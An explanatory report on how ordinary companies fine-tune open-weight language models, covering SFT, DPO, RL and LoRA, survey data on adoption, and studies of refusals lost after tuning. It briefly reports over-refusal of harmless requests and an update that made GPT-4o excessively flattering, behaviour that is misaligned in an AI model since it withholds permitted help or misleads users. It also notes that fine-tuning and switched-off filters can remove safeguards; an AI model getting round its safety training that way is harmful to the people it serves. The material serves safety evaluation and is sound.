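# How ordinary companies fine-tune and preference-tune open-weight AI models

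## Open weights, fine-tuning and preference tuning: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and train further. The original training data is usually not included. The organisation that trained and released the model is the upstream developer. A company that modifies or deploys it is a downstream company, and the model that company begins with is its starting model.

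Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Preference tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that a grading model scores higher. Companies turn to both when a general model fits their work badly. *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, from the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, lists the usual complaints: each change to the prompt fixes one failure and causes another, costs rise with use, and the provider changes the model, retires it or raises its price.

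Starting from someone else's model also saves most of the expense. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The initial training on raw text took about 47 of those days, and a company that starts from the released model can skip it.

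Suppose a retailer wants a support chatbot that answers questions about orders, returns and products. The retailer has manuals, a returns policy and several years of chat logs, and has just downloaded an open-weight model.

### What the download contains

The retailer now has the weights, usually some code for running them, a licence, and a model card, which is a published description of the model's purpose, training and limits. It seldom has the training code or the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which come with restrictive licence terms and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. The LessWrong post *open weights open source* illustrates the limitation with a company that wants a model with no knowledge of its competitors. The company would do best to delete mentions of them from the training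 data and retrain, which it can't do with the weights alone.

Disclosure of training data has become rarer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Olmo 3 is one of the exceptions. Its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage.

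Developers also leave most of their safety work out of the release, including the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests and the internal tests of whether it does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reviews the technical reports of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with published tests of what happens when somebody deliberately fine-tunes the model for harm. The paper cautions that developers may do such work without reporting it, but the retailer still cannot repeat a test it has never seen.

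Downloaded weights also come without supervision by the developer. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some upstream developers publish separate filter models alongside their weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can switch these filters off. No one can recall copies already in use. The retailer has to monitor its own chatbot for problems.

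### Four ways of changing a model

**Continued pretraining** is further training on large amounts of raw domain text, before any task training. The retailer would feed in manuals, catalogue entries and help pages, and the training would adjust the model's weights to predict each next token. The upstream developer's first training stage worked the same way, on a far larger scale. This stage doesn't use example questions and answers, so the model learns more about washing machines but doesn't get better at dealing with customers.

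The Olmo 3 project measured the effect of such a stage on its 7-billion-parameter model. After training the model on about 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, the team trained it on 100 billion more, chosen for mathematics, code and similar skills. Its combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, then fell to 54.4 after a further stage on long documents. In trials for that last stage, a mix with about two-thirds long documents lowered the score on a set of general tests by 2.5 points, while a mix with about one-third lowered it by 0.8. The rest of each mix was shorter text from the preceding stage. Including earlier data therefore helps preserve earlier skills, and a downstream company that has only the weights must find a substitute for that data.

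**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce example answers. The retailer would pair customers' messages with good replies from its logs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the customer's message, $y$ the example reply, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that, and $\theta$ the parameters being trained. If the reply reads "within 30 days" and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.2, that token contributes $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.6 increases the contribution to −0.51. Training raises such probabilities through many small changes to $\theta$. It treats good and bad examples alike, so if the logs contain replies that are curt or misquote the policy,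 the chatbot will learn to imitate them.

**Preference tuning** trains a model using comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method before presenting a new one. The older method has three phases. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT version. This requires training more than one model and generating new answers throughout training.

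Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. The argument starts from a known result: for any reward $r(x,y)$, the best possible model under the drift penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

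$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. A common model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Putting these together gives a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, that contains no separate reward model:

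$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to the whole answer $y$.
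- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model after SFT.
- $\Delta(y)$, the log-ratio, is the log of the first probability divided by the second. It is positive when training has made the answer likelier.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference.

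In an invented example of a preference pair, a customer wants to return opened headphones after 40 days, but the policy allows 30. The preferred reply explains the limit and mentions the manufacturer's warranty, and the rejected reply promises a refund.

| Log-probability of the whole reply | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −38 |
| Model after some training | −37 | −43 |
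| Difference (the log of the ratio) | +5 | −5 |

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. With $\beta=0.1$, the later figures give $0.1\times5-0.1\times(-5)=1$. Since $\sigma(1)=0.731$, the loss has fallen to 0.313. Under the reference model, the false promise was about 55 times as likely as the honest reply. Under the tuned model, the honest reply is about 400 times as likely as the false promise. The pair's weight in the next update has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-1)=0.269$, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. With $\beta=0.5$, the same shift would have reduced the loss to 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further effect on training.

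The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 for the preferred reply and −12 for the rejected one therefore give the same loss as +5 and −5, even though in the first case the preferred reply has become less likely than it was before tuning. Because DPO teaches only a ranking, a company still has to read what the tuned model writes.

The preferences can come from a model instead of people. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback Binarized, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the dataset's makers labelled the top-scoring one as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. A retailer that tunes a model on this dataset trains it to favour the kinds of answers GPT-4 scored highly.

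**Reinforcement learning (RL) on graded tasks** adjusts the model according to the scores it gets for attempting a task. The retailer might build a dummy copy of its order system and give the chatbot a case in which a parcel has arrived broken. A small program scores each attempt 1 if the chatbot ordered one replacement and no refund, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

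Most of the work is building the practice system and the grader, and Gradient Flow counts more than 25 start-ups that do this. Qualities the grader doesn't measure can get worse during training. When the Olmo 3 team extended RL on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, the score on one test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while a measure of general chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

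### LoRA adapters

Any of these methods can update all of a model's parameters. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper option: a small set of added parameters that the company trains in place of the full model and stores as a separate file. A model's weights sit in large matrices. For one such matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

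$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ sets the adapter's size, and the constant $\alpha$ scales its effect. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r=16$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, or 0.8% of that. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter does not change the model's output before training begins.

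LoRA's largest saving is in memory. For every number being trained, the computer must also store a gradient, which shows which way to change it, and running averages of past gradients. Frozen numbers need neither. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the file saved for each tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions and the base model they share would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. The saving in computation is smaller. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells tuning, LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. Both methods run the text through $W$ and pass the error signal back through it, and LoRA skips only the third step, computing a gradient for $W$.

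In Thinking Machines' experiments on Llama and Qwen models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapters covered all the layers and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. An engineer who copies the learning rate from a recipe for full fine-tuning will undertrain the adapter. LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold, which makes it a doubtful choice for continued pretraining. Even rank 1 was enough for RL, because a single score per attempt carries so little information.

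Two models with equal scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, so a safety result for one may not carry over to the other. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the starting model, which makes it easy to test the model with and without the adapter.

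### Refusals come from training too

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to refuse with the methods just described. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) includes a small-scale example. Its training set pairs 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. SFT on the first 80 pairs makes the model likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal.

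Commercial developers vary in how much safety training they do. According to Taraghi and colleagues, Meta safety-trained Llama 3 with SFT and then DPO, using some data to maximise refusals of unsafe requests and some to minimise refusals of borderline ones. Mistral, a French developer, documented no safety training for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and stated that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism". Two models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how much safe behaviour later fine-tuning could remove.

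The harmless examples in these datasets guard against over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A retailer's chatbot, for example, might refuse to recommend a spray to kill moths. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, added short harmless requests because its safety data would otherwise have paired short requests almost only with refusals. A model could then treat brevity as a sign of danger. XSTest, a public test that *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe ones.

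A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour caused by later training, and it can happen without bad intent. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, and the retailer's chat logs hold thousands of helpful replies and perhaps no refusals. The SFT objective rewards the model for matching those replies more closely and does not penalise it for forgetting to refuse. DPO's reference model gives limited protection, because the loss compares the two models only on the prompts in the preference data. If those prompts all concern parcels, the loss does not directly restrain how the chatbot answers someone who asks which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals after tuning on ordinary instruction data, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports similar damage from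 popular harmless datasets.

Identifying a regression under this definition requires comparing the tuned model with its starting model. If the Mistral model answered a dangerous question before tuning and still answers it afterwards, the chatbot is unsafe but there has been no regression. If a tuned model refuses less often than its starting model, the change may even be an improvement, provided the questions it no longer refuses are harmless ones about moths. The only way to tell whether tuning caused a regression is to give both models the same safe and unsafe prompts.

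### Own hardware and hosted services

The retailer can run the training itself, on machines it owns or rents. Customer records then stay under its control, and no outsider sees the data or the result. It can use free software such as TRL, a Hugging Face library whose documentation includes *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. The retailer can set every value, such as the learning rate, adapter size and training length, or accept the library's default settings, which apply unless the user changes them.

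With a hosted tuning service, the company sends its data to a provider, which trains the model on its own machines. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters. A *Bluesky Thread* (2025) on its launch describes the idea as making LoRA easy because it works well for most companies. Providers of closed models offer tuning too, and Stanford HAI explains that their customers can change a model without access to its parameters. A hosted service can inspect training data and test the finished model, but this is only a partial safeguard, because the Stanford brief describes small training sets that passed content filters and still undid a model's refusals.

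### Data, settings, safety checks

An outsider could learn most of what they would need to know about a company's tuned model by asking three questions. The first is what data the company used, including whose text it was, how it was gathered, and whether it contained any refusals. The second is what settings the company trained with, and whether somebody chose them or they were the tool's defaults. The third is what safety checks the company ran, and whether it also ran them on the starting model.

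*Before Retrieval Begins* gives its training settings in one paragraph: LoRA on seven types of weight matrix, rank 16, $\alpha$ of 16, a learning rate of 0.0002, three passes through the data, and eight examples per update. A reader can work out from this that the refusal training took about 60 updates in total. Like most works with recipes this complete, it is a research paper, and researchers publish so that others can repeat what they did. A retailer with a working chatbot has little reason to write up its settings, which may survive only in a configuration file on an engineer's machine.

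## Surveys, interviews and small projects: what is known about the ordinary firm

The retailer with the support chatbot may not need to train anything. It can rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every customer's message. It can also connect the model to a document search, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so that a question about returns adds the relevant page of the returns policy to the prompt. Both methods can affect which requests the chatbot refuses, but neither changes the weights, and only further training can remove safe behaviour from them. How much tuning matters for safety therefore depends partly on how many companies do it, and published estimates range from about one in ten to about four in ten.

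### How many companies tune

Most of the estimates come from firms with a commercial interest in the market. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) is a survey of engineers for Amplify Partners, a venture investor. *State of Agent Engineering* is a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps). *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) presents a survey for the investor a16z, which discloses a stake in OpenAI. A Chinese news article, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), summarises a survey that the polling firm Morning Consult ran for Menlo Ventures, another investor. Universities led only one of the studies, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with teams that build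 agents. Its co-authors include staff of IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaron, for Amplify Partners | Hundreds of engineers working with AI; published June 2025 | Respondents who fine-tune the models they use | 41% |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, April to November 2025 | Teams using SFT or RL | 6 of 20 |
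| LangChain | 1,340 people, November to December 2025 | Organisations that do not fine-tune | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues, for a16z | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million; published January 2026 | Trend in large companies' methods | Away from tuning; no percentage |
| Menlo Ventures, in 观察者网 | 400 US decision-makers, September 2026 | AI developers who train models further | 10%, up from 6% in 2025 |

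Much of the difference between the surveys' figures comes from who answered. In a talk on the Amplify results, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, the speaker said that researchers and research engineers did by far the most tuning in the sample, and an ordinary retailer employs neither. LangChain's questionnaire was open to the public, and 63% of respondents worked in technology. Menlo's lower figure comes from 400 AI buyers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, or about $10 million each. Menlo also found that 91% of the developers who tune rely on outside partners. If the remaining 9% can simply be multiplied by Menlo's figure for tuning, fewer than one AI developer in a hundred tunes without outside help.

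A company's size does not reliably predict whether it tunes models. Wang and colleagues write that start-ups often deploy tuned open models, while large companies have moved towards prompting and sending different tasks to different models. They surveyed only large companies, so their claim about start-ups must come from another source. *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a survey by the software vendor Cleanlab, found that companies in regulated industries were more likely to fine-tune open models.

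None of the percentages isolates open-weight models, since each would also include companies that tune a closed model through the provider's service. The interviews by Pan and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Seventeen of their 20 teams used closed models and three used open ones. One of those three had tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance, on chips the company already owned. So between one and three of the 20 had tuned an open model, unless a team counted as using closed models also ran a tuned open one.

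The teams gave practical reasons for not changing model weights. SFT and RL take a lot of work, and the company has to pay for retraining when it moves to a newer version of the model. Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Five teams used SFT, but three of them did so only for certain enterprise clients, when the client had suitable data and the cost was justified. The teams studied are probably more advanced than most, because the researchers began with large technology companies in their own professional network, and they describe the result as a record of the leading edge.

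Respondents may also not know whether their organisation has tuned an open-weight model, because some are unsure which of their models are open-weight. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers people at organisations with at least 100 employees, and consultants who serve such organisations. Among those who answered the relevant question, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

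### Growth in use and doubts about scale

Companies' use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. Databricks, a data company, runs a gateway, a service through which customers send requests to many different models. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 7.3% of the gateway's tokens in July and 30.9% by November. The data cover more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a steeper rise at Vercel's gateway, from about 11% of tokens in April to 62% on 22 August.

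Consultants and executives describe a slower change. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told IT Brew in August 2026 that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point." The software company SmartBear was testing where such models would save money. Tanium, a security company, was evaluating one, and Smartsheet, a work-management software company, was exploring several while relying mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon. An economist at the expense platform Ramp called the growth in business spending "marginal but meaningful".

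Both accounts can be right, because open-weight models can handle a large share of tokens even if few companies use them. In June, they handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had such a model in production. Agents make many calls to a model for each task, so a few heavily used products can add a lot to the total. Open-weight models are also cheap, so the same 29% of tokens accounted for less than 4% of spending. Ramp's economist, who tracks spending, would see little of that use.

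Companies can also use open-weight models without tuning them. SmartBear plans to send some of its existing prompts to an open-weight model, which requires no training. The investor Tunguz reports that 70% of the teams in a 2025 survey used open models in some capacity, although the write-up gives the sample as 375 in one place and 413 in another. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that 58% of 259 executives in a Capgemini survey expected to use more open-weight models. Both figures could include companies that download a model and never change it.

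Fireworks, which hosts open models for other companies, says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. This is the vendor's own figure, and a few large customers could account for most of the traffic. The research firm Forrester tells companies that the time for fine-tuned models has arrived, yet calls their release "still a relative trickle" across most enterprises. Its examples include the insurer Travelers, which announced a model for underwriting, and Tech Mahindra, an IT services company that tuned one for Hindi.

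### What a count of derivatives counts

Hugging Face calls a model on its site a derivative if somebody made it from another model. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and between 180 and 210 new ones a day. Rai (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure as over 300,000 in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The Next Web points out the discrepancy in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Different definitions can explain a gap of this size. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

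Many derivatives involve no training. The count includes quantizations, which are copies of a model stored with less precise weights to fit on smaller machines. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total includes all of these conversions, they make up about 19% of it.

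The derivatives also don't each come from a separate company. The third-largest source is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and versions ready for fine-tuning. Across Hugging Face in 2025, developers without an affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads and industry for about 37%. Many uploads are also little used. Hugging Face estimated in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads, and The AI Wire gives a figure of 85.6% for August.

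The retailer could add five derivatives in an afternoon by trying five learning rates and uploading every adapter. If it instead kept the good one on its own server, as a firm that trained on customers' messages probably would, the count would leave out the only model its customers used. The steady daily rate suggests that people keep building on Qwen between launches and that the tools for doing so have become easy to use, but it does not show how many firms are involved.

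### How product teams test their models

How companies test models after tuning them is even harder to measure. Interview studies describe how product teams test language models in general, and most of the interviewees only write prompts.

In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 19 practitioners described how they evaluate their products. Twelve of them worked in organisations of 500 people or fewer, so this study is closer to the ordinary firm than most. They mainly used models through a provider's interface, apart from a few experiments with tuning small local ones. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging its answers by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback, and 15 worked with subject experts. Thirteen used some automated tests, but none ran a full public benchmark suite on the finished product. One participant called such benchmarks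 "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

These methods suit a prompted product, where the provider has trained the refusals and the team mainly needs to know whether the answers are good. They would probably miss a safety regression in a tuned product. A designer testing it with questions about parcels is unlikely to ask which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. User feedback could mislead the team, since a customer who wanted a dangerous answer and got it has no reason to give a thumbs-down. The experts are more likely to find a regression, because some teams asked them to red-team the product, which means deliberately trying to make it fail.

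More resources don't necessarily lead to more systematic testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in South Korea for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* and found more attention to safety. The practitioners' projects included banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. Most preferred prompting to tuning, and they often kept their test cases as informal lists. But those with enterprise clients put considerable effort into testing for harmful, biased or brand-damaging answers. Some clients had their own rules, such as a ban on mentioning competitors, and teams without the expertise sometimes hired an outside vendor. A firm that already does this testing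 could extend it to a tuned model with little extra work, by adding some harmless questions to the list and running it on the starting model too.

The larger surveys include questions about testing but not about what the tests cover, so a company could truthfully report that it tests before release even if its test set were a hundred questions on one topic, such as parcels. In LangChain's sample, 52.4% of organisations ran tests on a fixed set of cases before release, and 29.5% did no evaluation. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they studied used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users.

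In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Fine tuning and it's effects on model safety*, a user put a more direct question to people who use tuned models in business. The user asked whether the models had become toxic, ignored instructions they used to follow, or invented more facts. The few replies contained only general advice and a developer's recommendation of their own free testing tool. Nobody posted a company's test results. There were too few replies to establish how often firms test, and a proper survey would need to put the same question to a much larger group.

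### C3 AI and Cisco

*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes two smaller projects that show why a company might go beyond prompting and document search. Developers at C3 AI, which sells AI software to large organisations, write code for the C3 Type System, a proprietary programming system that does not appear in public training data. On the company's internal coding tests, models with document search alone passed 11% of the time. Agents and tools raised the best commercial models to about 60%, but each response then took roughly two minutes, a long wait for a programmer in the middle of a task.

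C3 AI therefore had a small data-science group train its own model, Narwhal, using the company's existing code, documentation, internal tests and feedback from products in use. Lorica treats the project as a variation on a common recipe, in which a company tries several open models on its own tasks and picks the best. It then continues pretraining on domain text, usually with some general text mixed in, and applies SFT, preference tuning, RL or a combination. Narwhal handles coding in C3's system, documentation, customer support and tools for agents, while C3's wider platform works with models from many suppliers. The pass rates of 11% and 60% that led C3 AI to train a model are for other models, not Narwhal.

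C3 AI has repeated the process across five generations as stronger open models have appeared. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study wanted to avoid this repeated work. The starting model's safe behaviour could also have changed each time, because each new starting model comes with its own safety training, and a result from the previous generation doesn't carry over.

Cisco, the network equipment company, wanted a small model for cybersecurity, so it continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of security text. It is adding the model to XDR, its product for detecting and responding to attacks, and to other security work. Few ordinary firms could copy this method, because they don't have billions of tokens of text. A retailer's manuals and chat logs, for example, would come to a tiny fraction of that.

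A safety test of Cisco's model would be hard to design because security text describes attacks in detail and analysts have good reasons to ask how malware works. If the model answers more questions after training, that could be a lost safeguard or a cure for over-refusal, depending on who can use it. The starting model also matters. A model fresh from pretraining has few refusals to lose, so its safety depends almost entirely on what the company adds. Lorica's account covers usefulness, cost and staffing, and leaves unclear whether Cisco or C3 AI compared refusals before and after training.

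### Tuning that leaves no public record

Outsiders know about these projects because the companies had reasons to talk about them. C3 AI explained its decision on its own blog, where potential customers may read it. A retailer with a support chatbot has no such reason, and may not want competitors or lawyers asking what went into it. A company that tuned a model, disliked the result and went back to prompting has even less reason to write about it. Public cases therefore lean towards successes and firms with technical staff and something to sell.

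This selection makes it hard to infer anything about safety testing, even whether the public record overstates or understates it. Firms with research staff may test more than others, in which case the record makes practice look better than it is. But company blog posts aimed at customers may leave out tests that the company ran, which would make practice look worse.

Outside partners widen the gap. If Menlo's figure of 91% is roughly right, most companies that tune have handed at least part of the work to somebody else. The partner may hold the only full record of the data, settings and tests, and its contract may forbid it to publish them. Suppose an agency tunes the retailer's chatbot on a hosting company's machines. The chatbot adds to the host's traffic figures, and a manager who knows about it might answer "yes" in a survey, but it never appears on Hugging Face.

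Official statistics could avoid part of the problem, because a statistics office can question firms that have no interest in publicity. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, already asks enterprises whether they use open-source AI packages that their own employees have modified. It also asks whether they hired outside providers to develop or modify AI systems, but that item does not distinguish open models from commercial ones. Both items are too broad to count the firms that tune models. A firm could answer yes to the first after changing a few lines of code around a model, without changing its weights.

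## Default settings in public adapter files and training toolkits

No statistics office collects data on how firms tune models, such as the learning rates they use. The closest public record of tuning settings is the configuration file that accompanies each LoRA adapter on Hugging Face and is required to load it. Taraghi and colleagues collected these files for a census. They then trained 264 models using popular data and common settings, and measured how the models' refusals changed.

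### A census of adapter files

The census began with the metadata of 834,963 models. The researchers discarded entries with invalid fields, then kept the 50,465 models that had a configuration file and a tag for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that train a small set of added parameters. They could read 49,982 of these files, equal to about 6% of the original number of models. The census excludes models whose owners retrained every weight, because those models have no such file.

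LoRA accounted for 48,007 of the files, or 96%. The table below ranks starting models and dataset tags separately.

| Starting model family | Files | Dataset tag | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 13,421 | tweet_eval | 432 |
| Llama | 6,679 | UltraFeedback Binarized | 257 |
| Gemma | 5,661 | ag_news | 138 |
| Mistral | 3,908 | UltraChat 200k | 124 |
| GPT-2 | 1,757 | GLUE | 67 |

The five most common dataset tags account for 1,018 files, about 2% of the total. The other 98% may have a tag for a less common dataset, a tag too vague to identify one, or no tag. Hugging Face doesn't enforce a standard model card, so uploaders can leave the field empty.

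In the adapter files, the most common rank was 4, the most common scaling constant $\alpha$ was 16, and the most common dropout was 0.1. Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's signals during training to discourage memorising. The researchers counted each value separately, so the counts don't show how many files used all three together.

The most common values are not the defaults in Hugging Face's PEFT library, which implements the LoRA method of Hu and colleagues and currently sets rank 8, $\alpha$ of 8 and no dropout. So the people who uploaded adapters with these values either chose them, copied them, or used another tool that supplied them. Copying seems likely in at least some cases, because an example in the PEFT documentation has an $\alpha$ of 16 and a dropout of 0.1, though its rank is 16. If so, tutorials may influence the settings in public adapters as much as defaults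 do.

The configuration file omits the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Like the counts of Qwen derivatives, the census counts files rather than firms, and it misses private adapters.

### Popular datasets and who wrote them

Three of the five dataset tags have little to do with chatbots. The tweet_eval and ag_news collections train models to sort short texts into categories, and GLUE is a benchmark. The two most common conversation datasets were UltraFeedback Binarized and UltraChat 200k, and language models wrote most of the training text in each.

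ChatGPT wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of about 1.5 million conversations for UltraChat. A later filter for grammar, coherence and helpfulness kept about 200,000 of them. In UltraFeedback, language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 scored them. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that Taraghi and colleagues used for a follow-up.

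A company that tunes on such data trains its model to imitate other companies' models, presumably including their caution. In a retailer's chat logs, by contrast, human agents wrote the replies, and few customers asked for anything dangerous.

Both conversational datasets have had more influence than their tag counts suggest, because they were used to train Zephyr, a well-known open chat model, and because one of them, UltraFeedback, appears in tutorials. The first example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for preference tuning with TRL, trains a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. An example in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Trainer*, from the EasyDeL toolkit, trains a Llama model on part of the same dataset.

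### What tuning on popular data did to refusals

For their experiment, Taraghi and colleagues tuned one chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from each of the four leading families, using LoRA and three rarer methods. IA³ learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn artificial tokens to add to every input, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

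Each method ran under six settings, which varied the dataset, the use of SFT or DPO, the number of epochs (one or five) and the learning rate (0.00002 or 0.001). Every run used about 20,800 examples. A software problem prevented DPO on Gemma, and the remaining combinations, with three repeats, produced 264 models. The researchers dropped 10 that crashed when generating text and 19 that could no longer hold a reasonable conversation, leaving 235.

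Each model then answered HEx-PHI, a public test with 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, labelled the answers, and the safety score is the percentage labelled safe. The researchers compared each tuned model's score with that of its starting model. On average, the score fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

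That average is a poor guide to public adapters because two of the four methods tested, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, account for only 1,088 files in the census, about 2%. They also caused most of the drop in scores. P-Tuning lowered the score in all 11 categories of harm and Prompt-Tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each raised it in six. The gain over the starting models was statistically significant for IA³ but narrowly missed significance for LoRA (p = 0.059).

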